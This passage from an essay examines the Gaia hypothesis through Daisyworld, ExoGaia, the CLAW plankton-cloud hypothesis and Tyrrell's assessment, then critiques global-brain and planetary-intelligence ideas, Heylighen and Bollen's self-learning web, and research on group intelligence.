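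Their first evidence was the composition of the air. Methane reacts with oxygen and lasts only about seven years in the atmosphere, so organisms must constantly replace it. Without life, nearly all the nitrogen would end up dissolved in the sea as nitrate, and carbon dioxide would dominate the air, as it does on Mars and Venus. Their second evidence was the climate. The sun has brightened by at least 30% since life began. Under the dimmer early sun, an atmosphere like today's would have left the Earth's average temperature well below freezing, yet rocks from that time show there was liquid water.

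The hypothesis has a weak form, that life affects its environment, and a strong form, that life keeps the environment fit for life. New World Encyclopedia's *Gaia theory* calls the weak form "influential Gaia". The chemistry of the air establishes the weak form, but Lovelock and Margulis reached the strong form partly by assuming that each gas has a purpose. Making methane takes up to 5% of the energy that photosynthesis captures, so they reasoned that the gas must do something important. They suggested that it carries hydrogen to the upper atmosphere, where the hydrogen escapes, and that this helps maintain the oxygen level. They compared asking what methane does to asking what fibrinogen, a clotting protein, does in the blood. But fibrinogen has a function because animals whose blood clotted left more offspring, and nothing similar had happened to planets. Their paper also describes the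 first free oxygen as a catastrophic pollutant that must have destroyed a vast range of species, which is a counterexample to the strong form.

The strong form also has stronger and weaker versions. In another 1974 paper, *Homeostatic Tendencies of the Earth's Atmosphere*, the pair wrote that living things use energy to keep conditions at the optimum for life. Lovelock (1989), in *Geophysiology, the Science of Gaia*, claimed only that conditions stay "tolerable". Clarke (2019), in *Margulis, Autopoiesis, Gaia*, reports that Margulis called Gaia an emergent property of the interaction among organisms, their planet and the sun; she did not think of it as an organism.

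### Daisyworld

Critics objected that organisms could not regulate a planet without foresight. Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008), in *Daisyworld*, explain that Lovelock invented a simple model to answer them. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, describe an imaginary planet with no clouds, almost no greenhouse effect and only two species, white daisies and black daisies. Let *W* and *B* be the shares of the planet that each covers, and *x* the share of bare ground. Then

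d*W*/d*t* = *W*(*x*β<sub>W</sub> − γ)

d*B*/d*t* = *B*(*x*β<sub>B</sub> − γ)

*x* = 1 − *W* − *B*

Daisies die at rate γ, which Watson and Lovelock set at 0.3. They spread at a rate that depends on the bare ground left and on β, which depends on the local temperature *T* in degrees Celsius:

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − *T*)²

Growth is therefore fastest at 22.5°C and stops at 5°C and 40°C. The daisies affect the temperature through their albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. White daisies have an albedo of 0.75, bare ground 0.5 and black daisies 0.25, so the albedo of the whole planet is

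*A* = 0.75*W* + 0.5*x* + 0.25*B*

The planet's temperature settles where the heat it radiates equals the sunlight it absorbs:

σ(*T*<sub>planet</sub> + 273)⁴ = *SL*(1 − *A*)

Here σ and *S* are constants and *L* is the brightness of the sun. Finally, dark patches are warmer than light ones:

*T*<sub>local</sub> = *T*<sub>planet</sub> + 20(*A* − *A*<sub>local</sub>)

When both species persist at steady numbers, *x*β must equal γ for each, so both must grow at the same rate. The growth curve is symmetrical, which means one species must be as far above 22.5°C as the other is below it. The last equation makes black daisies 20 × 0.5 = 10 degrees warmer than white ones, so black daisies live at 27.5°C and white ones at 17.5°C, however bright the sun is. At those temperatures β is about 0.92, which leaves a third of the planet bare. Substituting the black daisies' temperature into the last equation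 gives

*T*<sub>planet</sub> = 32.5 − 20*A*

If the sun brightens, black daisies become too hot and white ones replace some of them. The planet then reflects more light, and its temperature falls slightly. Solving the equations for three levels of brightness gives the following results.

| Brightness (*L*) | Lifeless planet | Black daisies | White daisies | Planet with daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
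| 0.8 | 11°C | 55% | 12% | 25°C |
| 1.0 | 27°C | 27% | 40% | 22°C |
| 1.2 | 41°C | 10% | 58% | 20°C |

The regulation has limits. Above a solar brightness of about 1.36, only white daisies remain, and the planet starts to warm. When the sun becomes too bright even for them, they die out and the temperature jumps to that of a lifeless planet.

Watson and Lovelock tried to break the regulation by adding white clouds that formed above black daisies, so that black daisies cooled the planet too. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still stabilised the temperature. Watson and Lovelock concluded that the details hardly matter as long as growth peaks at some temperature and falls off on either side.

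That conclusion depends on the daisies' preferred temperature staying fixed. In 1998 Robertson and Robinson published a version in which it could evolve. On a hot planet, daisies that grow best in heat outcompete those that grow best at 22.5°C, so the daisies adapted to the planet's temperature and stopped regulating it. Lovelock and the Earth system scientist Timothy Lenton replied that real organisms can adapt only so far, and that regulation returns if the model includes such limits. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) also found that mutation and selection can widen the range of sunlight over which the daisies regulate temperature. Whether life stabilises a planet therefore depends partly on whether organisms can more easily change their surroundings or their own tolerances, and Daisyworld cannot show which is true of the Earth.

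### A population of one

The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle read Lovelock's popular book on Gaia soon after it appeared in 1979, and recalls that it "both delighted and infuriated" him. The *New York Review of Books* rejected his critique, but *CoEvolution Quarterly* published it in 1981 with replies from Lovelock and Margulis.

In a critique that Meynell and Lopez quote at length in *Gaia*, Doolittle argued that organisms will help the planet only if selection penalises those that do not. But the penalty for damaging the atmosphere might not come for thousands or millions of years. By then, mutants that spent no effort on helping would have replaced all the others.

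Richard Dawkins made a related objection in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). Animals regulate their temperature because those that did it better left more offspring. For the Earth to have acquired regulation this way, there would have to have been many rival planets, most of them dead because their regulation had failed, and the successful planets would have to have sent copies of their life to new ones. In the terms used earlier, the Earth is not a unit of selection.

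This is a decisive objection to the claim that methane exists for the good of the biosphere. But it does not show that regulation is impossible, because organisms can affect the climate without sacrificing anything. Algae release oxygen as a waste product, so a mutant would gain nothing by holding it back. In Daisyworld, a white daisy keeps itself cool and cools the planet only as a side effect. Side effects can do harm as easily as good, though, so believers in Gaia still have to explain why these effects should produce stability overall.

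### Selection by survival

Doolittle later changed sides, proposing in 2014 that selection can work through survival alone, without reproduction. Suppose 900 of 1,000 groups of organisms each have a 50% chance of dying out in every period, while the other 100 have a protective feature that lowers the chance to 25%. After five periods, about 28 of the ordinary groups and 24 of the protected ones remain. The share of groups with the protective feature has risen from 10% to 46%, though none has reproduced. Doolittle points out in *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* that groups that survive longer also have more time to acquire a second protective feature, then a third.

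Doolittle looked for a population of rivals in the Earth's past instead of on other planets. All living things today descend from one ancestral organism or species, which biologists call LUCA, the last universal common ancestor. LUCA must have had contemporaries whose descendants all died out. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, and Doolittle regards present-day life as the clade that outlasted its rivals.

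This gives him a population, but it does not explain global climate regulation. LUCA's descendants and their rivals lived under the same atmosphere, so a stable climate would have helped all of them. Competition among clades might explain features that benefit only the clades that have them, such as a reliable genetic code, but it can't easily explain a benefit that every competitor shares.

Doolittle's book *Darwinizing Gaia* (2024) includes an approach he calls "it's the song, not the singers", among several others. Many different microbes can carry out each step of the nitrogen cycle, and the cycle persists as species come and go because other species can live on its products. Doolittle suggests that selection can favour cycles that keep recruiting species. This approach seems more promising, because a cycle stops if it fails to attract the organisms it needs. But a cycle can persist without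 making the planet more habitable.

Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, sympathise with Gaia but think Doolittle is solving the wrong problem. They argue that a theory of the whole Earth has to be consistent with natural selection, just as it does with gravity, but does not have to follow from natural selection. They also complain that he says little about the environment and ignores decades of computer models.

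Meynell and Lopez instead argue that Gaia can be an organism without being a unit of selection, because an organism is defined by its parts working together to keep the whole going. This avoids Dawkins's objection, but the philosophers whose definition they adopt also expect little conflict within an organism. The biosphere is full of predators, parasites and competitors, so it is far from Queller and Strassmann's organism corner, even if its chemical cycles are well integrated.

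### Many attempts on one planet

In *Selection for Gaia across Multiple Scales*, Lenton, Daines and colleagues (2018) use different explanations at different scales. Natural selection can explain how microbes living close together come to recycle one another's waste, because the effects of their actions soon reach them. At the scale of the planet, the effects are too slow and too widely shared for this to work, so they appeal to "sequential selection", in which one system goes through many states over time. If life destabilises its environment, extinctions follow and the system reorganises. This continues until the system reaches a stable arrangement, which then lasts.

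A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose only one reorganisation in ten produces a stable state, but stable states last 1,000 million years on average and unstable ones 10 million. Ten reorganisations then yield about 1,000 million years of stability and 90 million of instability, so the planet spends about 92% of its time in stable states even though most reorganisations fail to produce one. The argument holds only if some life survives every crisis, because complete extinction would end the series.

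### How often model planets survive

Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres*, simulated life on 900 abstract planets to see how often it would keep them habitable. In their model, ExoGaia, the atmosphere can contain eight gases, some that trap heat and others that reflect sunlight. Geological reactions turn one gas into another, and a setting called connectivity gives the probability that a reaction links any two gases. On most planets, these reactions alone would eventually make the atmosphere far too hot for life.

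The researchers usually introduced one species of microbe when a planet first reached the microbes' preferred temperature. Mutation then produced new species that ate and excreted different gases. Below the preferred temperature, warming makes the microbes multiply, so they eat more of the insulating atmosphere and cool the planet again. Above it, warming kills microbes, so the gases build up and warm the planet further, usually until everything dies.

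The researchers simulated 100 planets at each of nine levels of connectivity and ran the simulation 100 times for each planet. The table gives the results for five of those levels.

| Connectivity | Planets where life never became established in any run | Planets where life survived to the end of every run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 77 |

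Across all nine levels, life never became established on 237 planets and always survived on 305. On the other 358, the outcome varied between runs. Some of these were "bottleneck" planets, where life either died out early or lasted to the end. On others, which the researchers called "critical", it could die out at any time.

Connectivity mattered because planets with more reactions were more likely to have loops that turned the microbes' waste back into food. Long survival therefore depended largely on the planets' geology. The percentages can't be applied to real planets, because Nicholson and colleagues chose a set of gases that trapped heat on average, which made habitable temperatures more likely, and kept the star's brightness constant. But the model does show that regulation without selection among planets doesn't require extraordinary luck. About a third of its planets kept their life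 every time, although none competed or reproduced.

### We could only be on a survivor

Intelligent observers take a long time to evolve, so they can only find themselves on a planet that has stayed habitable for a long time, whether through self-regulation or luck. The Earth's long record of habitability is therefore weaker evidence for Gaia than it seems. This effect is called observer bias or, more often, the anthropic principle.

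Observer bias leaves open whether the Earth stayed habitable through luck or self-regulation. In a hypothetical set of a million planets with life, half of those that regulate themselves stay habitable long enough for observers to evolve, and so do one in a thousand of the rest. If 1% of the planets regulate themselves, about 5,000 of them survive along with 990 lucky ones, so an observer is probably on a self-regulating planet. If only 0.01% do, 50 survive along with about 1,000 lucky ones, so an observer is probably on a lucky planet. Either way, the observer sees a planet that stayed habitable, and nobody knows which percentage is closer to the truth.

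In 2020 the British oceanographer Toby Tyrrell simulated 100,000 planets with randomly chosen climate feedbacks and ran each one 100 times. About 9% stayed habitable for three billion years in at least one run, but most of these did so in fewer than ten runs. This suggests a planet may need both helpful feedbacks and luck, though these proportions depend on how Tyrrell generated the feedbacks.

Arthur and Wilkinson treat the anthropic explanation as a null model, a baseline that any theory of Gaia has to improve on. One way to do that is to find a regulating mechanism on Earth and measure whether it works.

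### Plankton and clouds

The best-known candidate is the CLAW hypothesis, named after the initials of Robert Charlson, Lovelock, Meinrat Andreae and Stephen Warren, who published it in *Nature* in 1987. It proposes a feedback loop with four steps:

1. Many marine plankton produce a compound that breaks down into dimethyl sulphide, a gas that escapes into the air.
2. The gas turns into sulphate particles, and water vapour condenses on these to form cloud droplets.
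3. More particles divide a cloud's water into more and smaller droplets, which makes the cloud reflect more sunlight and cools the sea.
4. The change in temperature and sunlight alters how much dimethyl sulphide the plankton produce.

If plankton produce more of the gas in warm, sunny conditions, the loop opposes warming. Charlson and colleagues estimated that offsetting the warming from doubled carbon dioxide would take roughly twice as many of the particles on which droplets form. They said they were unsure of the direction of the last step.

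Patricia Quinn and Timothy Bates, atmospheric chemists at a US government laboratory, reviewed over twenty years of evidence in *The case against climate regulation via oceanic phytoplankton sulphur emissions* (2011) and found problems throughout the loop. Measurements showed that bursting bubbles release many particles of sea salt and organic matter, which also form cloud droplets, whereas the original argument assumed that sulphate from plankton supplied most of the particles over the remote ocean. Sulphate from dimethyl sulphide often settles on existing particles instead of forming new ones. New particles form mainly higher in the atmosphere, and winds can carry them a long way before they reach low clouds, so the plankton below a cloud have little control over it.

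If plankton sulphur supplied a quarter of the particles, for example, emissions would have to rise fivefold to double the total. Quinn and Bates also found that the response of clouds to extra particles depends in complicated ways on air movements and rainfall, and that models predicted only small changes in dimethyl sulphide as the climate warmed. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its steps, so several weak responses in a row leave almost no regulation. Quinn and Bates concluded that plankton probably do not control cloud particles in this way and that it was time to retire the hypothesis.

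The loop might even amplify temperature changes. In 1991 Michel Legrand and colleagues reported that Antarctic ice from the last ice age contained more of a compound that forms only from dimethyl sulphide. If plankton produced more of the gas when the planet was already cold, they made it colder. Researchers have since questioned how well the ice records emissions. But Lovelock himself suggested in 2006 that warming could reduce emissions, because a warm surface layer cuts plankton off from nutrients in deeper water.

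Plankton affect clouds in some places. In 2015 Daniel McCoy, Susannah Burrows and colleagues estimated that particles from marine life substantially brighten summer clouds over the Southern Ocean. This supports the weak form of the Gaia hypothesis. The strong form requires a complete feedback loop, in which plankton also respond to temperature changes in a way that reliably opposes them.

### Tyrrell's assessment

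One failed mechanism does not refute Gaia, because others might exist. In *On Gaia* (2013), Tyrrell assessed the wider evidence by comparing the strong form of the hypothesis with two rivals. In the first, geology and astronomy determine the environment, and life adapts to it. In the second, which he calls coevolution, life and the environment affect each other without tending to make the environment suit life.

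Tyrrell found that the Earth is often not very well suited to life. For most of the past million years it has been colder than today, with ice sheets covering land where forests could grow. Nitrogen makes up 78% of the air, but most organisms can't use it in that form, and a shortage of usable nitrogen limits growth across much of the ocean. The environment hasn't been especially stable either. Lovelock and Margulis wrote in 1974 that the oceans had never frozen, but geologists have since found evidence that ice reached the tropics at least twice between about 720 and 635 million years ago. Tyrrell accepted that life has transformed the atmosphere, but pointed out that coevolution predicts this too, and concluded that coevolution fits the evidence best.

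This is a strong case against the claim that life keeps conditions at their optimum, but a weaker one against Lovelock's later claim that they stay tolerable, since life survived the ice. The later claim is also harder to test, because conditions might have stayed tolerable by luck. Even if the climate is regulated, life might contribute little. When the planet warms, rain dissolves silicate rocks faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet over hundreds of thousands of years. Plants speed up this process, but it would work without them.

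### Humanity as infection or immune system

Writers who compare the Earth to a body disagree about humanity's role in it. In *Healing Gaia* (1991), Lovelock wrote that humans behave in some ways like a disease-causing microbe or the cells of a tumour. In *Blessed Unrest* (2007), the American environmentalist Paul Hawken instead compared the worldwide movement for the environment and social justice to an immune response. Planetary defence could also support the view that humans protect the Earth. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour, and no other species could protect the biosphere from an impact.

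Comparing humans to an infection of the planet, or to its immune system, tells us little about what humans are. A microbe counts as an infection because it harms a host that has a welfare, or at least an evolved way of working. The organisms that first filled the air with oxygen killed many others, but we don't call them a disease, because we descend from the survivors and need the oxygen. Immune systems protect bodies because bodies with better defences left more offspring, but no similar process of selection shaped humans to defend the planet.

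The infection image is also dangerous in the same way as the Nazi image of the national body, because it treats human welfare as irrelevant. Climate change and extinction are good reasons to change how people live because they harm people and other animals, whether or not the Earth is an organism that can fall ill.

### Planetary intelligence

*Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (2022), by the astrophysicist Adam Frank, the planetary scientist David Grinspoon and the physicist Sara Walker, defines planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates across a whole planet and is part of how the planet's systems work. It describes four stages a planet might pass through.

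| Stage | What characterises it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Life exists but has little influence on the planet | The early Earth |
| Mature biosphere | Life and the planet are linked by strong feedbacks | The Earth after oxygen built up |
| Immature technosphere | Technology changes the planet in ways that threaten its own survival | The Earth today |
| Mature technosphere | Technology and the biosphere sustain each other | None known |

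They also propose five properties of a planet with such intelligence. Its large-scale behaviour emerges from its parts, and it has networks that carry matter, energy and information. Some of that information is "semantic", meaning it matters to the system's survival. The planet contains complex adaptive systems, which change in response to their surroundings. Finally, it is autopoietic, meaning it produces and maintains the conditions for its own existence. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker think today's technosphere lacks this last property because it consumes what it depends on.

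The stages are useful for comparing planets, but the first three come from the history of one planet and the fourth is a hoped-for future. There is no evidence that planets normally pass through them in order. The fourth stage resembles Wong and Bartlett's "homeostatic awakening", but does not depend on their extension of urban scaling to civilisations.

The five properties do not amount to group agency. Semantic information is the closest to belief, since it could include a chemical signal that helps microbes avoid poison. But a forest could have all five without having aims or any feedback that resolves a contradiction. Calling its feedbacks "knowledge" makes them sound more like a mind than they are.

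Humanity has much more knowledge than a forest but no general procedure for acting on it together. Scientists can measure the warming that fossil fuels cause, and governments can accept the findings while their countries keep burning those fuels. The ozone treaty comes closer, because its members receive regular scientific assessments and have tightened their limits several times since 1987, but it covers only one problem. A mature technosphere might need many such arrangements, or one institution with much wider powers. Either could contain group agents, but the oceans, forests and microbes would still have no part in forming those agents' aims.

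## Humanity and its networks as a global brain

An older and narrower idea than planetary intelligence leaves out the forests and oceans and treats people and their means of communication as a brain. In *World Brain*, Wells (1938) proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia that a large staff would constantly revise, and which might be a network with copies in several places. He hoped that shared knowledge would give people a common purpose and so bring peace. His "brain" would mostly have been a memory, since nothing in it would make decisions. He also assumed that people who agree on the facts will agree on what to do, but two countries can agree on how much water a river carries and still fight over it.

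In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Teilhard de Chardin held that a layer of thought, the noosphere, had spread around the Earth on top of the layer of living things. He described the noosphere as having its own circulatory system, nervous system and "cerebral system". He expected it to end in a kind of shared super-consciousness, because he thought evolution makes things more conscious as it makes them more complex.

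Some later writers tried to support the global brain idea with numbers. The British author Peter Russell, who popularised the phrase "global brain" in 1982, and the physicist Gottfried Mayer-Kress suggested that a new level of organisation appears once a system has about ten billion well-connected parts. This was the figure they gave for neurons in a brain, and it is nearly the number of people on Earth. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen rejects this as a coarse analogy and points out that the brain has closer to 100 billion neurons. Even a matching count would prove little, because roughly four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and people born without one are still conscious.

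### People as cells

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has worked out the analogy in most detail. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) treats people as cells and their communications as a nervous system. He calls a system living if it constantly produces its own components, and argues that the only society that does this is the global one, because every country imports people, goods or knowledge. He doesn't think it matters that societies rarely reproduce, because people who never have children are still alive.

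For the nervous system, Heylighen adapted a list of functions from the systems theorist James Grier Miller.

| Function | In an animal | In society |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Sense organs | Reporters, researchers |
| Interpreting | Perception | Experts, politicians, public opinion |
| Carrying signals | Nerves | Communication media |
| Forming associations | Learning at synapses | Scientific discovery, social learning |
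| Remembering | Neural memory | Libraries, schools |
| Deciding | Higher brain functions | Government, markets, voters |
| Acting | Nerves that activate muscles | Executives |

This improves on matching railways to arteries, because Heylighen says explicitly that one function can be spread over many parts. But the table shows only that somebody in the world performs each task, not that they all do so for the same whole. The row for deciding, for example, covers nearly 200 governments whose decisions often conflict.

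The biologist Gregory Stock had proposed a similar idea in *Metaman* (1993), his name for humanity merged with its machines. Heylighen recounts that Stock compared the growth of railways and communication networks to that of arteries and nerves. The book appeared during the wars in Yugoslavia, where people were killing their neighbours despite having telephones, television and a common language.

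Heylighen is more careful about conflict, describing humans as "genetically ambivalent" towards their societies. He compares humanity to a sponge or slime mould, whose cells can also survive alone, rather than to an ant colony. He concedes that humanity is not yet a superorganism, because people can profit from others' efforts without contributing. He thinks shared norms can restrain these free riders, since people who break a norm are usually in a small minority and face pressure to conform.

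He also denies that a global superorganism would be totalitarian. He bases this on the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as there are kinds of disturbance to deal with. No central authority could have enough responses to run a whole society, so to survive, a superorganism should let its members make most decisions themselves. This is a good argument against central planning, but it is less reassuring about dictators, who may care more about staying in power than about how well their country copes with disturbances.

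*The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology* (Schmalzried, 2025) compares Heylighen's hopeful view with that of Nate Hagens, who also calls humanity a superorganism but means that it consumes resources without anyone steering it. Both start from the fact that people across the world now depend on one another. Whether this is good depends on what it leads people to do, which the word "superorganism" doesn't specify.

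### Links that strengthen with use

In 1996 Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen tried to turn the metaphor into something they could test. The authors of web pages chose all the links by hand, and no author could know more than a tiny fraction of the pages worth linking to. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, proposed that the web should instead learn its links from the paths its users take. They had three rules:

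1. Frequency: when a user goes from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
2. Transitivity: when the user goes on from B to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
3. Symmetry: when a user goes from A to B, the link from B to A gains 0.3.

Suppose someone goes from "mind" to "thought" and then to "idea". The links from "mind" to "thought" and from "thought" to "idea" each gain 1, the two reverse links each gain 0.3, and the link from "mind" to "idea" gains 0.5, although nobody has clicked on it. If a second person takes the same path, that unused link will have gained 1 in total, as much as from one direct click, and may become strong enough for users to see. The first rule therefore selects among visible links, and the other two supply new candidates.

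They tested the rules on a network of 150 common English nouns with weak random links. Visitors saw one noun and the ten nouns most strongly linked to it, and chose the one of the ten that seemed most closely associated with it. They ran two experiments, each with over 600 people, and added the symmetry rule in the second. At the start, the top links from "mind" were "table", "order" and "figure". After 4,200 choices across the network, they were "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". Related words also formed groups, one of which included "authority", "control", "power" and "influence".

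The main weakness was what Bollen and Heylighen called the attractor effect. A few well-connected words drew most of the visitors, which strengthened their links further, while the links of words outside this cluster developed little. People also tended to pick from the first ten words they saw, and only about one in four asked for more. As with the ants' scent trails, an early lead could grow for no good reason. The two experiments still produced groups of words that overlapped by 76%, which suggests that the starting links did not matter much. Bollen and Heylighen acknowledged that two experiments are too few to settle this.

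Once a network has learned such links, it can use them to answer vague questions. Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, suggested doing this through spreading activation, and called such processes the web's "thoughts". Each word in a query passes activation to the words it is linked to, in proportion to the strength of the links, and the activation arriving at each word adds up. If "building", "work" and "paper" start with an activation of 1 and have links of strength 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 to "office", then "office" receives 1.2. In their prototype, these three words brought up "office".

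### Is this how neurons learn?

The rules come from an idea that the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb published in 1949. When one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection from the first to the second grows stronger. In its simplest mathematical form, the change in the strength *w* of a connection is

Δ*w* = η*xy*

where *x* and *y* are the activities of the two neurons and η is the speed of learning. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs*, a short account by Bollen and Heylighen, makes the comparison directly: a page corresponds to a neuron, a link to a synapse, and a user's visit to two pages in a row to two neurons firing in close succession.

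The frequency rule does resemble learning in the brain, but timing matters more there than Hebb's formula implies. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo found that a synapse between cultured rat neurons grew stronger if the sending neuron fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fired just after. If neuron A fires just before neuron B, the synapse from A to B should therefore strengthen and any synapse from B to A should weaken. The symmetry rule instead strengthens the link in both directions. That makes sense for word associations, but the rule is about meanings and doesn't come from the brain.

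The experimental network also never weakened a link. Unpopular links only fell in rank as others gained strength. Neurons can't work this way for long. If their connections only ever strengthened, the neurons would eventually drive one another to fire as fast as they could, and the brain has several ways of scaling those connections back.

A bigger difference is in what the parts contribute. A neuron can take part in a thought about minds without knowing what a mind is. In the experiment, every link got its meaning from a person who already knew that "mind" goes with "thought". The network collected these judgements very efficiently without needing to understand anything.

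Something like the frequency rule is now widely used. In 2023, testimony in the US government's antitrust case against Google showed that its search engine uses records of which results people click. The proposal was therefore useful as engineering, whether or not it was a step towards a global brain.

### Speed and bandwidth

A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world through optical fibre, and some hundredths of a second to cross the brain. Most of the delay in human networks comes from people, who may need several minutes to read a message and days to answer it.

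People also exchange far less information than parts of a brain do. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speech carries about 39 bits per second in each of the 17 languages they studied. Roughly 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain. If each carried only one bit per second, together they would still carry about five million times as much as speech. Pictures and video convey more than speech, but people can take in only part of them.

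Heylighen sees this difficulty, noting that people can get food from society (at a fast-food restaurant, for instance) about as fast as they can digest it, but exchange information with society much more slowly than their own brains process it. He expected wearable computers and direct connections between brains and machines to close the gap. A whole can still use slow connections for some purposes, as a parliament does when it makes decisions at the speed of speech. But humanity can't combine its members' perceptions moment by moment at that speed, as a brain combines what the two eyes see.

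### A shared error signal

Hebb's rule strengthens whatever happens often, including mistakes. Brains also have signals that indicate whether things went better or worse than expected. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that certain neurons in monkeys release more dopamine after an unexpected reward and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. Roughly,

error = reward received − reward expected

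The dopamine reaches large areas of the brain at once, so many synapses can adjust to the same result.

Bollen and Heylighen observed that the web has no such mechanism and wrote that it "evolves, but does not adapt". Their own rules don't supply one, because a click shows only that a link attracted someone. They suggested counting a click only if the user stayed on the page for a while. That would help, but people also stay on pages that are false or make them angry.

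Heylighen offers prices as society's error signal, since producers can infer from a rising price that supply has fallen short of demand. He admits that prices leave out harms such as pollution. Wikipedia may be a better example of error correction within the web, because its editors look for mistakes and contradictions and have procedures for settling disputes. This gives Wikipedia some claim to hold views of its own, but it does little with them apart from revising its articles.

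### Attention

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, many processes in the brain compete for attention, and the information from the one that wins becomes available to all the others. Someone who notices smoke while reading stops reading, looks for the fire and remembers where the door is, so one piece of information changes what the whole person does.

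Humanity has no equivalent of a brain's ability to focus on one thing and act on it as a whole. A World Cup final may attract over a billion viewers, but they don't go on to do anything together, and most other people are busy with something else. The first months of the Covid-19 pandemic came closer to a shared focus, because nearly every government was dealing with the same threat, but governments closed borders at different times and competed for masks. A honeybee swarm is better at settling on a single option. Its scouts silence those advertising other nest sites until one site wins.

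### Parts with their own interests

Unlike neurons, people can gain from faking connections. Heylighen praised PageRank, Google's method of rating a page as important if important pages linked to it, but the method gave businesses a reason to buy links. In 2011 the *New York Times* reported that the retailer J. C. Penney had appeared at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding" for months, helped by thousands of links on unrelated sites. The company denied having approved the links, and Google moved its pages far down the rankings.

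In 1996 Heylighen and Bollen expected a web that learned from everyone to be more reliable than any index made by individuals. That is reasonable if users only want to find things, but once a high rank brings in money, some users will produce whatever behaviour the ranking rule rewards. The company that owns the ranking also has a financial interest, because it earns money from advertisements. Heylighen is right that people lose little by sharing information and often benefit from it. This explains why so many people contribute to the web for nothing, but it doesn't mean that what they share is true.

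By Bartha's test, the last three differences all count against the inference that humanity thinks and acts as one, because a brain's unity depends on its parts sharing errors, attending to the same thing and not working against one another. They don't count against smaller inferences, such as that a search engine could learn useful associations.

### One superorganism and no rivals

In July 2010, the science writer Carl Zimmer objected to an essay by Robert Wright suggesting that the internet was turning humanity into a superorganism. Zimmer accepted the word for ant colonies, because their members specialise, communicate and make collective decisions that determine whether the colony survives and founds new ones. He asked what collective decision Facebook had ever produced, apart from getting the actress Betty White on *Saturday Night Live*. Wright had described only one superorganism, so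 Zimmer also asked how such decisions could have helped some superorganisms survive while others died.

The first half of this objection needs some qualification, because humanity has made a few important decisions together. One was to eradicate smallpox, in a campaign that both the United States and the Soviet Union supported during the Cold War. But, as with the ozone treaty, governments made that decision through an institution, the World Health Organization. Telephones only helped them make it, so the example gives little support to the claim that a communication network is a group agent.

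The second half applies to humanity the objection Dawkins made to Gaia. Heylighen argues that rival superorganisms are unlikely to form, because countries that cut themselves off fall behind, as North Korea did, and worldwide communication pushes people towards the same standards. He means this as reassurance, but without rivals, selection between superorganisms can't explain why the parts of this one should serve the whole. His example of a childless aunt doesn't solve this problem, because she inherited her organs from a long line of ancestors who did have children.

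Heylighen could appeal to cultural group selection instead, but that gives no general reason to expect all of humanity to cooperate if norms spread by helping one group defeat another.

### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

A network may help people solve problems even if it is not a brain. Psychologists have measured the problem-solving ability of small groups, and their results also matter for accounts that describe machine intelligence as a population of interacting agents.

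People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called *g*. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* that groups have a similar factor, which they called *c*. In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked on tasks including brainstorming, solving visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip. The average correlation between a group's scores on different tasks was 0.28. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and it predicted how well the groups later played draughts against a computer.

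If we take five tasks and assume that every pair has the same correlation *r*, the share of variation due to the first factor is

(1 + 4*r*)/5

With *r* = 0.28, the first factor would account for about 42% of the variance. Each factor would account for 20% even if the five tasks were uncorrelated, so 43% is less impressive than it sounds. But it is similar to the figure for individual intelligence tests.

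Surprisingly, the members' average intelligence correlated with *c* at only 0.15 across this study and a second one with 152 groups. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and worse if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women scored higher on the test of reading emotions.

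In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined data from this line of research and found only weak support for a general factor. Most of the variation in performance seemed specific to each task. They also argued that groups that hardly tried could have produced the correlations. For example, if scores on two tasks are unrelated except that one group in ten makes little effort and scores two standard deviations lower on both, the correlation between the tasks is about 0.26, almost the same as in Woolley's first study.

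Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta published a different criticism in the same year. In three studies with 312 people, they did find that groups differed in general ability, but the members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women improved a group's performance.

Christoph Riedl and colleagues replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Their sample is much larger than Bates and Gupta's, so *c* is harder to dismiss as an accident. But the researchers included Woolley and Thomas Malone, who had helped introduce the idea, and no independent team has settled the disagreement about individual intelligence. It seems fairly likely that some groups work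 better together across many tasks, but much less certain how far this depends on anything besides their members' abilities.

These findings don't extend easily to humanity as a whole. Most of the groups had between two and five members, who could all hear each other. Researchers found the factor by comparing hundreds of groups on the same tasks, but there is only one humanity to test. A high score also wouldn't make a group an agent, since the researchers chose the tasks and the group needed no aims of its own.

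### What happens when a crowd can see itself

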